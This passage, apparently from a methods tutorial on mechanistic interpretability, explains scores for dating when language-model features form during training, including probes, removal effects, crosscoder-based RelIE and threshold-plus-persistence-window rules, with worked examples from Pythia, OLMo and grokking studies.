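Two other scores compare a feature with its final version:

firing similarity(t) = correlation between fₜ and f_T over the sample

direction similarity(t) = (dₜ · d_T) / (‖dₜ‖ · ‖d_T‖)

Both scores equal 1 at the last checkpoint by construction. They date the feature's convergence to its final form, which may come well after the network first had a useful version of it. The two scores can also give different dates, since Stecher and colleagues find that firing patterns settle well before directions do.

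Firing similarity alone can't show whether an early version of a feature fires too broadly or too narrowly. Suppose the final feature fires on 100 of 20,000 tokens, and all activations are equally strong. An early version that fires on those 100 tokens and 300 others has a correlation of 0.50 with the final feature. So does an early version that fires on only 25 of the 100 tokens and no others.

Direction similarity is hard to interpret at low values. In the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, the cosine between two randomly chosen directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the two directions are still almost at right angles.

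Neither score works for a feature that disappeared before training ended, because there is no final version to compare it with. A simple fix is to compare every checkpoint with the one where the feature was strongest, as long as the dictionaries cover that part of training.

### Agreement with a labelled concept

If the researcher has labelled the tokens, say by whether each is a plural noun, two proportions show how well a feature matches the label:

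purity(t) = (labelled tokens on which the feature fires) / (all tokens on which it fires)

coverage(t) = (labelled tokens on which the feature fires) / (all labelled tokens)

Purity on its own gives birth dates that are too early. If the sample has 1,000 plural nouns and a detector for "-ists" fires on 20 of them and nothing else, its purity is 1.00, but its coverage is only 0.02, so it is not a general plural feature.

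Probe accuracy measures whether the whole activation contains the concept, whichever features carry it:

accuracy(t) = (new examples the probe classifies correctly) / (all new examples)

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 5% of tokens are plural nouns, a probe that always predicts "not plural" is right 95% of the time. He and colleagues balanced their labels so that guessing would give 50%. They also kept all prompts with the same noun in the same data split, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing the nouns it would be tested on. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy stayed below 56%. For dating, the most important control is a probe on the untrained network. If the probe already succeeds at step 0, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned the feature during training.

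Even a well-controlled probe can read information that the network never uses, as in the bracket-matching networks described earlier.

### The effect of removing the feature

The most direct test of use is to delete the feature and measure what happens to the loss or to performance on a task:

removal effect(t) = loss without the feature − loss with it

The main problem with scoring a feature by deleting it is that another feature can compensate. If a network picks the right verb whenever either of two plural features is active, deleting either one alone has no effect, so both score zero, even though deleting both ruins the network's performance.

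Stecher and colleagues report that in Pythia-160M, removing 51 long-lived features together raised the prediction error by 0.90 nats, while removing 52 narrow ones left it essentially unchanged. Removing features one at a time did not reveal this difference, because features that fired broadly and features that fired narrowly then seemed about equally important.

The removal effect can also date a feature's formation too late. A feature may form before the later layers have learned to respond to it, and removing it will then have almost no effect. The removal effect is therefore suitable for dating when the network began to use a feature, but not for dating when the feature formed.

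### Relative Indirect Effects

Bayazit and colleagues turned removal effects into a score for comparing checkpoints. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on the middle layer of three models, using about 400 million tokens for each. The main results come from triplets of checkpoints. Each model also has an earlier checkpoint that they used only in pairs.

| Model | Triplet (training tokens) | Extra early checkpoint |
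|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 128 million |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3,048 billion | 2 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 550 million |

The task is verb agreement. For Pythia and OLMo, the test set has 3,577 sentence openings, such as "The octopi", each with a correct next word ("have") and a wrong one ("has"). BLOOM is multilingual, so its tests cover several languages.

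The calculation starts from how much the model prefers the wrong word:

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the researcher sets the feature to zero:

IE = m(feature set to zero) − m(feature intact)

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.30 and "has" 0.10. Then m is log(0.10/0.30), or −1.10. With the feature removed, both words get 0.20 and m is 0. The indirect effect is 1.10, and its positive sign means the feature was helping.

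Testing every feature on every sentence at three checkpoints would take about 176 million separate interventions. Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects instead, with a method called integrated gradients:

estimated IE = −a · (average slope of m at feature values 0, 0.1a, 0.2a, …, 0.9a)

Here a is the feature's actual activation, and the slope is how fast m changes as the feature's value changes. Averaging over ten points matters because a feature's influence can level off, so the slope at its full value might be nearly zero even though removing the feature would change the answer. This takes less computation because one set of slopes covers all the features. The researchers then average over the examples and set effects below 0.1 to zero.

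The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE = (|IE₁|, |IE₂|, |IE₃|) / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

For example, a feature might have estimated effects of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.30 at three checkpoints. The first is below the cut-off, so it becomes 0. Dividing each value by the new total, 0.75, gives the RelIE vector [0.00, 0.60, 0.40]. The vector therefore omits the feature's small effect at the first checkpoint.

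The published vectors include features that gain, keep and lose their influence on the task:

| Model | What the feature responds to | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-1B | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| BLOOM-1B | Relative pronouns in five languages | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-1B | Nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
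| BLOOM-1B | Main verbs in English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-1B | Regular plural nouns (entry 675) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-1B | Regular plural nouns (entry 10692) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The preposition feature emerges late in training, long after Pythia's accuracy on the task has levelled off. The relative-pronoun feature matters about equally throughout, and the English main-verb feature matters less over time. The "man" feature matters early, hardly at all in the middle, and again at the end, so comparing only the last two checkpoints would make it look new.

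The two OLMo entries are harder to interpret because they have almost the same description and one seems to take over completely from the other. The network may have replaced its plural feature, or the crosscoder may have split one lasting feature into two entries, as Ge and colleagues found with their features for repeated text. Comparing the two entries' directions would help show which happened. A share of zero shows only that a feature has little measured effect on verb agreement at that checkpoint. The feature could still exist and do something else.

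To test the estimates, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten features with the largest effects on each kind of sentence, one at a time, from both checkpoints in a pair. They compared the ratio of the measured effects in the two checkpoints with RelIE and with the relative decoder norm. The rank correlation with RelIE averaged 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, against 0.787 and 0.843 for the norm. The norm's lowest correlation was 0.316, on one kind of sentence in Pythia's earliest pair, where RelIE's was 0.934.

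This is good evidence that the gradient estimates match the actual effects of removing features. It is weaker evidence that RelIE is a better presence score than the norm, because the test selected features with large estimated effects and judged them by their removal effects, which RelIE is designed to estimate.

They also trained the crosscoders from three random seeds and checked how much the model's loss rose when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations. For Pythia's triplet, the average increase was 0.03 at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the last. The early figures are low partly because the early model already predicts badly, but the last one suggests the crosscoder misses a fair amount of what the finished model uses. The people who described the features did not see the RelIE values, which removes one source of bias.

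RelIE is a flawed score for dating features because a feature's share at one checkpoint depends on its effects at the others. Effects of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 at three checkpoints give shares of one third each. If the last effect is 4.0 instead, the shares become 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the feature seems to arrive late even though its early effects are the same. RelIE is useful for finding at which checkpoints a feature's influence is concentrated, but applying the threshold to the indirect effects themselves is a better way to date its birth.

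### An early mechanism that the mature model hides

RelIE also discards the sign of the effect, which can matter a great deal. The preprint *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models give the repeated name a higher probability. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, well below chance, even though its general prediction error was falling steadily. The nine other 160M training runs in the study had a similar dip.

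Dahiya and Blondin traced the problem to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. A head keeps the same position in the network throughout training, so it doesn't have to be matched across checkpoints, and only its function has to be dated. They first used one set of prompts to pick out heads that seemed to do harm. They then replaced each of these heads' outputs on new prompts with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. They used an average because the output from a single other sentence could have carried over that sentence's name.

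The replacement improved the preference for the right name in all four models tested. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, the improvement was statistically clear in only two models. When the researchers changed which name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' support shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying names.

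The finished model also has a head that instead lowers the score of the repeated name. In Pythia-160M, this head gave the second mention of the name 0.9% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. Putting the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. So the early model was already copying names but had not yet learned to suppress the repeated one, rather than having a weak version of the mature mechanism.

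A researcher who started from the finished model would find the suppressing head and date its function to between steps 2,000 and 3,000, but could easily miss the copying heads, which were already doing harm by step 2,000. *Copying Before Suppression* doesn't establish when the copying began or why it came first. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes another early component that is easy to miss. Early in training, the main head that carries a subject's number to the verb in Pythia-1B is in layer 15, but by the end of training the main one is in layer 13.

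The sign of an effect can reverse during training at a single place in the network. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second mention of the name, the model's preference for the right answer, measured as the difference between the two names' output scores, rose by 0.95 at step 2,000 and fell by 4.12 at the end of training. Taking absolute values and dividing by the total, as RelIE does, would turn these effects into shares of 0.19 and 0.81. That looks like steady growth in importance, but the information at that token went from harmful to essential. Recording the signed effect at every checkpoint avoids this mistake. A rule that counts only helpful effects would miss the early period.

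The choice of which model output to measure also matters. In the finished Pythia-1B, replacing the suppressing head's output with an average reduced the preference for the right name by 1.59, but the model was still correct 99% of the time. Judged by accuracy, the head would have seemed unimportant. Probabilities and output scores are more sensitive because they change before the answer does.

### Keeping a feature instead of removing it

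The opposite of a removal test is to keep a few features, discard the rest and check whether the model still behaves the same way. Bernas and colleagues did this at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven language models. At each one they broke the activations into components, using four standard mathematical methods rather than SAEs, and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each component:

âₜ(x) = bₜ + Σᵢ zᵢ · uₜ,ᵢ(x) · vₜ,ᵢ

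Here vₜ,ᵢ is a component's direction, uₜ,ᵢ(x) is its strength on token x, zᵢ is its weight and bₜ is a fixed offset. The weights minimize the change in whatever the researcher wants to preserve, plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. The researchers then put the reconstruction âₜ(x) back into the model and measured the model's predictions on new text.

The result depended heavily on what the weights were chosen to preserve. Weights chosen to reproduce the activations added up to 73.0% of the maximum. Weights chosen to preserve the model's predictions added up to only 6.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Yet this second set reproduced the activations badly, with an error of 0.959, where 1 is the error from using the average activation for every token. Most of the variation in the activations therefore had little influence on these predictions. A presence score based on how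 well a dictionary reconstructs activations may mostly measure variation that the network hardly uses.

A keeping test can also reveal compensation. In the network with two interchangeable plural features, removing either one has no effect, but keeping only one of them preserves the behaviour. If a feature is sufficient but not necessary, something else can probably do the same job. However, the test cannot show that the model normally relies on the feature, and a heavily reduced activation may be unlike those the later layers usually receive.

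Bernas and colleagues state that their results are not onset dates. They fit new components at every checkpoint rather than following individual ones, so the 6.6% kept at one checkpoint may have little in common with the 6.6% kept at the next. A researcher could adapt the method by choosing a feature with one of the tracking methods above and testing at every checkpoint whether keeping it preserves a particular behaviour.

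### Matching the score to the question

The researcher should choose the score before looking at the curves, because choosing it afterwards makes it easy to pick the date that fits a favoured explanation.

| Question | Score | Check to run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| When did this dictionary entry become active? | Firing frequency | Read the texts it fires on at each checkpoint |
| When did the activations start to contain the feature strongly? | Decoder norm, divided by its maximum | Where the norm is zero, use Latent Scaling or a probe |
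| When did it start firing as it does at the end? | Correlation with the final firing pattern | Use another reference checkpoint for features that vanish |
| When did its direction settle? | Cosine with the final direction | Compare with the cosines of random directions |
| When did this entry come to represent a named concept? | Purity and coverage together | Look for narrower features that cover part of the concept |
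| When could the concept first be read from the activations? | Probe accuracy | Test an untrained network and shuffled labels |
| When did the network start to depend on the feature? | Signed change in loss or task output after removal | Remove similar features together |
| When did the feature become enough to support a behaviour? | Change in output when only that feature remains | Test whether removing it also has an effect |
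| At which checkpoints is its influence concentrated? | RelIE | Report the signed indirect effects as well |

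## Defining birth with a threshold and a persistence window

Dating a feature's birth from its presence scores requires a threshold, θ, and a rule for scores that reach θ and then fall back. The simplest rule picks the first checkpoint at which the score reaches θ, but a single noisy measurement can produce a false birth date. A persistence window reduces this risk by accepting a crossing only if the score stays at or above θ for several consecutive checkpoints.

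### Published rules

No published definition of an SAE feature's birth seems to require a sustained run of checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues come closest, with a four-of-six criterion for persistent features. Most published sustained-run rules come from research on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later, often abruptly. These rules date a jump in test accuracy rather than the birth of a feature, but they must also handle scores that rise and then fall back.

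In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) train small networks to add numbers modulo 113. They test each network on unseen sums every 100 steps and date grokking to the first of five consecutive tests with at least 95% accuracy. The preprint *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses four consecutive tests at or above a chosen accuracy.

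*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) requires at least 98% accuracy on three tests, because at high learning rates accuracy can swing back and forth across the threshold without settling. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses two tests to date when small language models learn to copy repeated text. Both papers are single-author preprints.

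### The rule applied to features

Let t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on be the steps of the checkpoints, s(t) the presence score at step t, and W the length of the persistence window in checkpoints. The same rule for a feature is then:

birth time = the earliest tₖ such that s(tⱼ) ≥ θ for every j from k to k + W − 1

confirmation time = t₍ₖ₊W₋₁₎

When W is 1, the birth is the first crossing. The score at the checkpoint just before the birth is always below θ, since otherwise the run would have started there. So if the scores are accurate, the feature reached the threshold after tₖ₋₁ and no later than tₖ.

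Here is a made-up series for one feature:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With the threshold θ at 0.20, the score first crosses it at step 1,000 but drops to 0.09 at the next checkpoint. A persistence window of W = 3 checkpoints moves the birth to step 8,000, the first of three consecutive checkpoints with scores above θ (0.31, 0.27 and 0.35). The onset then lies between steps 4,000 and 8,000, and the researcher can confirm it at step 32,000, the third of those checkpoints.

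Raising θ to 0.30 moves the first crossing to step 8,000. With W = 3, the score of 0.27 at step 16,000 breaks the run because it is 0.03 below the threshold. This delays the birth from step 8,000 to step 32,000, with confirmation at step 128,000.

Someone looking for the training text that produced a feature needs the birth time, since the text must have come before it. A developer watching a model train would know about the feature only at the confirmation time. If a paper reports one without saying which, readers can misdate every feature by W − 1 checkpoints. For Janati and colleagues' rule of five tests, the error would be 400 steps.

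With a fixed θ, nothing that happens after confirmation can change the date. This property matters for monitoring, and some of the alternatives lack it.

### When the first crossing is the better choice

The preprint *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) studies small networks learning addition modulo 97. Truong recorded test accuracy every 100 steps and kept only checkpoints from before accuracy first reached 95%. Truong could reasonably ignore what happened after that because the study needed checkpoints from before grokking.

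Accuracy in these runs sometimes falls back below 95% long after grokking, so keeping every checkpoint below 95% would have put some late checkpoints into the "before" group. This would have affected 47 of about 6,000 recorded points in the 20 main runs. That is less than 1%, but the networks at those points had already learned the task, so the study needed to exclude them.

A persistence window would have caused a similar error. If accuracy reached 95%, dipped and then recovered, the window would start at the recovery, and the checkpoints before it would count as pre-grokking.

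Using the first crossing was safe because noise could hardly have produced it. The test set contained about 4,700 sums, and guessing gets about 1% of them right, so a network that scores 95% even once has learned something about addition. The preprint *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) also does not require sustained success in two of its experiments. One of them counts the first evaluation in which at least 72 of 80 comparisons are correct. Each comparison has 18 candidates, so guessing would get four or five right.

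In the preprint *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) show how much can depend on the rule. They trained 25 two-layer networks with a standard design and 25 with a modified design that has fixed-length activations and several other different settings. Every run lasted 50,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set, and they tested accuracy every 200 epochs.

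| Two-layer networks | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exceeded 95% accuracy | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Average epoch of the first crossing | 18,368 | 1,608 |
| Runs that never fell back to 95% or below | 3 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Runs above 95% at the end | 23 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The modified networks learned the task much sooner and relapsed less often, but fewer of them finished above the threshold. Hampton and colleagues chose the first crossing as their main measure before running this experiment, and added the persistence measures after seeing the results. The first crossing is the right measure for comparing how soon each design learns. Requiring accuracy to stay above 95% until the end would have mixed the speed of learning with its stability and left seven of the 50 runs without a date.

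Feature scores rarely show such a clear gap between absent and present. They are often noisier, especially when the researcher trains a new SAE at each checkpoint, and a real feature may score only a little higher than an absent one. The first crossing is then a poor default, but it is still worth reporting beside the windowed date. If the two dates differ a lot, the researcher should check what the feature responded to at the early crossing. The crossing may have reflected noise, or a real feature that disappeared too soon to satisfy the persistence window.

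### Allowing for a missed checkpoint

In the made-up series, the strict rule with θ at 0.30 treats a dip to 0.27 the same as a complete disappearance. There are two common ways to tolerate small dips.

A looser rule requires only m passes out of W checkpoints. With θ at 0.30 and two passes required out of three, the birth returns to step 8,000, because the scores at 8,000 and 32,000 pass. The first checkpoint in the window must also pass. Otherwise, requiring two out of three at θ = 0.20 would put the birth at step 4,000, where the score is only 0.18.

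The other way is to use separate thresholds for entry and exit. The feature counts as present once its score reaches 0.30, and remains present until the score falls below 0.20. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off with every small temperature change. In the series, the feature's score reaches 0.30 at step 8,000 and never falls below 0.20 again, so the feature satisfies a window of three checkpoints. Its birth is at step 8,000 and its confirmation is at step 32,000.

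A two-of-three rule accepts a score of zero in the middle of the window, so it suits SAEs that sometimes fail to learn a dictionary entry. An exit threshold of 0.20 would reject that score but accept any number of scores between 0.20 and the entry threshold, which is useful when the score hovers around the entry threshold.

A third variant has no window length to choose. It sets the birth at the earliest checkpoint from which the score stays at or above θ until the end of the record. Applied to the series, it happens to give the same dates as W = 3:

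| Rule | Birth with θ = 0.20 | Birth with θ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Three in a row | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Two of three, starting with a pass | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Enter at 0.30, exit below 0.20 | – | 8,000 |
| At or above θ to the end | 8,000 | 32,000 |

The drawback of "above to the end" is that it is stricter for earlier births. A birth at step 8,000 counts only if the feature's score stays above θ at all four later checkpoints, but no checkpoints follow step 128,000. If θ were 0.50, the feature would pass only at that last checkpoint and would still get a birth date.

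Wilam (2026), in the single-author preprint *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked the neurons that respond most to each of 169 elements of the Python language and looked for the point at which each group of neurons stopped changing. A group counted as settled when the share of its neurons still in the group at a later checkpoint rose above 0.70 and stayed there to the end of the series. Twelve groups seemed to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens, the last point in their series. But the comparison at that point covered a shorter stretch of training than earlier ones, which raised the share, and there was no later point to expose the error. Wilam then corrected the rule, partly by requiring checkpoints after the crossing.

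The "above to the end" rule also handles lost features badly. Howe measured a score for induction heads in Pythia-70M. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The score reached 0.93 but fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule could not give a birth date before that fall, although the heads had formed long before. Further training can also cancel a date the rule has already given, if the score later drops below the threshold.

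### Setting the threshold

Common thresholds are a fixed value, a fraction of the feature's maximum, and a value based on measurement noise.

A fixed threshold is the easiest to explain and to compare between studies. The choice of threshold hardly matters if the score rises steeply between two checkpoints. Howe reports an induction score of 0.019 in Pythia at about 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next checkpoint examined, so any threshold between those two numbers gives the same date. The choice matters much more when the score rises slowly or the threshold is close to the highest score the network can sustain.

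The preprint *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares the first step with 95% accuracy and the first step with 99% accuracy in 29 runs. In one group of runs, the 99% date was 1.0 to 1.5 times as late as the 95% date, and in the other it was 2.8 to 18.5 times as late. The 95% dates formed a single group, so this split was not good evidence of two kinds of grokking. In some runs, accuracy stayed between 95% and 98% for a long time after grokking, so the 99% date marked the end of those fluctuations.

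A fixed threshold can also miss real but weak features. For example, a threshold of 0.30 will miss any feature whose score never exceeds 0.25.

Setting the threshold at a fraction of each feature's maximum avoids this. Half the maximum in the made-up series is 0.25, which puts the birth at step 8,000 with W = 3. But as with decoder norms, the date depends on the rest of the run. If training had stopped at step 32,000, half the maximum would have been 0.175 and the birth would have been dated to step 4,000.

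One unusually high score can even prevent a birth from being confirmed. If the last score were 0.90 instead of 0.50, the threshold would rise to 0.45 and only the last two checkpoints would pass, too few to confirm a birth. Howe had intended to date abilities in Pythia models by when they reached half of each run's maximum score, but an outlier late in one model's training made this rule fail. The rule had already failed in Howe's work on grokking, so Howe switched to absolute thresholds.

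The most serious problem with setting the threshold at a fraction of a feature's maximum score is that noise can pass it. If an absent feature's scores vary between 0.02 and 0.08, half the maximum is 0.04, and many of its scores will exceed that. A researcher who uses fractions therefore also needs a minimum score. Yongzhong Xu's preprint combines a relative threshold with a fixed one for a different quantity, a measure of how much the order of two training updates affects the result. The measure must exceed ten times its starting level, and because that level can be close to zero, it must also exceed 20.

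The remaining option starts from the noise. The researcher measures the average score of features that are known to be absent, and then the noise floor, which is how much a score varies when the network has not changed. If the average is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, a threshold three standard deviations above the average is:

θ = 0.05 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.17

With W = 3, this dates the birth in the series to step 4,000. The score of 0.22 at step 1,000 is more than four standard deviations above the average, so it was probably not ordinary noise. The feature may have existed briefly at that point.

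Repeating the measurement on the same checkpoint gives the noise floor. Wilam drew two sets of prompts from the same design and used each to find the 5% of neurons that respond most to a Python element. In trained checkpoints, the two groups of neurons overlapped by about 84%, so changing the prompts alone replaced about 16% of the neurons. In an untrained model, the overlap was 28%. A noise floor measured at the end of training could therefore be much too low for the earliest checkpoints, when many births occur. Researchers should measure it at several points in training.

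Whichever type they choose, researchers should repeat the analysis with other thresholds. Wilam tested every threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. A birth date that stays the same over a wide range of thresholds is much more convincing than one that depends on a single value.

Some researchers avoid thresholds. The preprint *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that earlier work used either a threshold or the point where the score rises most steeply. It instead fits three connected straight lines to the score, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and dates emergence to the point where the first two meet.

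These methods date different parts of the same rise. Suppose a score is 0 until step 1,000, climbs steadily to 1 at step 3,000 and then stays there. The fitted join is at step 1,000, while a threshold of 0.5 gives step 2,000. On a smoother, S-shaped curve, the steepest point would also be near the middle. The fitted join works well for finding the start of a clear rise, but it needs the later part of the curve and assumes that the curve is flat, then rises, then is flat again.

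### The trade-off between false births and missed ones

A longer window prevents false births but makes real ones harder to detect. Both effects are easy to calculate if errors at different checkpoints are independent.

Suppose an absent feature has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 100 checkpoints. That is the chance a researcher would get by setting θ so that 95% of the scores from absent features fall below it. The probability of at least one crossing is:

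1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

With W = 1, then, 99.4% of absent features get a false birth. The probability that three particular checkpoints in a row all cross is 0.05³, or 0.000125. A run can start at the first checkpoint, or at any of the next 97 if the checkpoint before it is below the threshold. With W = 3, the probability of a false birth is therefore about:

0.05³ × (1 + 97 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0116

This is a huge improvement, but dictionaries are large. Among 10,000 absent features, about 116 would still get a false birth.

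Now suppose a real feature passes at each checkpoint 90% of the time. It passes three in a row only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The same calculations for other rules give:

| Rule | Absent features that get a false birth in 100 checkpoints | Real features that satisfy the rule from their first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 99.4% | 90% |
| W = 2 | 21% | 81% |
| W = 3 | 1.2% | 73% |
| W = 5 | 0.003% | 59% |
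| 2 of 3, starting with a pass | 36% | 89% |
| 4 of 5, starting with a pass | 0.2% | 85% |

A real feature that fails the persistence test at first is usually dated late rather than missed, as long as it lasts. The average delay is about 0.7 checkpoints with W = 3 and about 1.9 with W = 5. This delay is minor late in a Pythia run, where checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. But where each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the previous one, a delay of two checkpoints quadruples the estimated birth step.

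The two-of-three rule gave a sensible result for the made-up series, but it allows about 30 times as many false births as three in a row. Four out of five is better than three in a row on both measures, but it needs five checkpoints to confirm a birth, and a feature that exists at only three of them can't qualify. Rules that allow misses are also somewhat more likely to date a real feature too early, because a false crossing shortly before the real onset can count as the start of the window.

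These figures probably understate the rate of false births, because errors at neighbouring checkpoints are often correlated. Suppose the overall chance of a false crossing is 5%, but a false crossing at one checkpoint raises the chance at the next to 50%. The probability of false crossings at three given consecutive checkpoints is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, 100 times the earlier figure. Over 100 checkpoints, W = 3 would assign a false birth to about 47% of absent features instead of 1.2%.

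Correlated errors have several likely sources. Researchers often use the same sample of text at every checkpoint, so a quirk of the sample affects all the scores. In SAE-Track, errors in one SAE can carry over to the next, and a crosscoder's shared scores can spread one error to every checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often adds to the problem because the network changes less between measurements, so the extra scores provide little new evidence.

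Using new text at each checkpoint, or SAEs trained from unrelated seeds, makes the errors more independent. A longer window helps only if the errors fade within it. A probe that succeeds because of a flaw in the labels will pass at every checkpoint, so no window will remove the false birth.

### Births that the record can only bound

Statisticians call a date censored when the data show only that it falls before a point, after a point or between two points. All three cases occur with the birth dates of features.

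A birth is left-censored if the feature is already present at the first checkpoint. In Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B, the first checkpoint was at 4.19 billion tokens, or 0.2% of training. By then, everything that Wilam had expected to see forming had already formed. The birth of such a feature should be recorded as "at or before 4.19 billion tokens", because using the first checkpoint as the birth date would make all these features appear to have formed together.

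Wilam's original rule produced a similar error on a short branch of later training. It made all 169 groups of neurons seem to settle at the branch's first checkpoint, because nearly all the scores were above the threshold from the start. A crossing should count only if the series has at least one earlier score below θ.

All other births are interval-censored, meaning that the onset falls somewhere between two checkpoints, which can be far apart. In OLMo-2, Howe found no ability to copy repeated text at 1 billion tokens and a clear ability at 21 billion, the next checkpoint examined. Dating the birth to 21 billion tokens would be misleading, because it could have happened anywhere in that 20-billion-token gap. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* handles this well by recording the gap between the last check below the criterion and the first that meets it, and counting a predicted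 date as a match if its error is no larger than that gap.

Right censoring happens at the end of the record. If a feature never reaches the threshold, its birth can only be later than the last checkpoint, if it happens at all. A feature may also reach the threshold too late to be confirmed. With θ at 0.45 and W = 3, the made-up feature passes at steps 64,000 and 128,000, but the record ends before a third checkpoint could confirm its birth. The researcher should record an unconfirmed birth between steps 32,000 and 64,000 rather than mark the feature as absent.

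Leaving out right-censored cases makes the average epoch too early. Only eight of Hampton and colleagues' 25 standard one-layer networks exceeded 95% accuracy within 50,000 epochs, and those eight did so at epoch 37,350 on average. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952. This is still a lower limit, because those 17 would have needed more than 50,000 epochs or might never have succeeded. Hampton and colleagues report both averages, which is good practice.

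### Measuring the window in steps or tokens

A window of three checkpoints covers very different amounts of training when the spacing is uneven. In the made-up series, a window that starts at step 1,000 covers 3,000 steps, while one that starts at step 32,000 covers 96,000. Wilam's checkpoints have the same problem, with three in a row covering 2,000 steps early in training and more than 100,000 near the end.

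The birth of a feature that lasts 10,000 steps could therefore be confirmed early in training but not later. Comparing the two periods would then make it seem that short-lived features form only at the start, even if they form throughout training.

A better persistence window sets both a minimum duration, D, and a minimum number of checkpoints. The birth is then the earliest tₖ from which the score stays at or above θ through the first checkpoint at least D steps later, with at least the minimum number of checkpoints in that stretch. With θ at 0.20, D at 20,000 steps and a minimum of three checkpoints, the made-up feature is born at step 8,000 and confirmed at step 32,000. Late in the series, a single gap between checkpoints can exceed D, so without the minimum number, two scores would be enough to confirm a birth.

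Tokens are a better unit than steps for comparing models. A window of 5,000 steps covers about 10 billion tokens in Pythia but about 21 billion in OpenCoder, because each OpenCoder step uses twice as many tokens.

A fixed duration makes the rule stricter where checkpoints are closer together. With D at 2,000 steps, a Pythia feature born at step 64 has to pass at seven checkpoints, from step 64 to step 3,000, while one born at step 50,000 has to pass at only three. If each has an independent 90% chance of passing at any checkpoint, the early feature satisfies the rule on the first attempt 48% of the time and the late one 73% of the time. Requiring a fixed share of passes, such as 80%, reduces this difference when the windows contain enough checkpoints. Another option is to use only some of the early checkpoints for confirmation and the rest to narrow the date.

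## Testing the rule for false and misdated births

A threshold and a persistence window will give birth dates for almost any set of scores, even if the network has formed no new features. Calculated false-birth rates are only a rough guide, because they assume independent errors. Researchers therefore need to test the rule on cases where they know the right answer. They can sensibly start by measuring the noise, then run the rule on data with no births, insert artificial births, vary the settings, and finally repeat the analysis on other training runs.

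### Measuring the noise floor

When researchers measure one checkpoint repeatedly to estimate the noise floor, each repeat should change everything that could reasonably have been different, including the text sample and the random seed of the SAE or probe. If only the text changes, the estimate leaves out the noise from training the SAE or probe.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, gives a detailed example from OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element of Python, such as a "for" loop, Wilam generated two sets of prompts from the same eight code patterns, but with different variable names and surrounding code. Each set produces a profile with one number per neuron, showing how much more the neuron responds to the element than to the same word in another role, such as inside a string. The distance between the two profiles is the noise unit:

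d = √( 2 · (1 − cosine between the two profiles) )

The median cosine at the end of training was 0.986, which gives a d of about 0.17. Wilam then expressed the change between checkpoints in multiples of d. The first two checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, differed by 8.56d. By 84 billion tokens, the change over 1,000 steps had fallen to 3.56d. If it had fallen below d, new prompts could have changed the profile more than 1,000 steps of training did, and Wilam could not have dated anything to within 1,000 steps.

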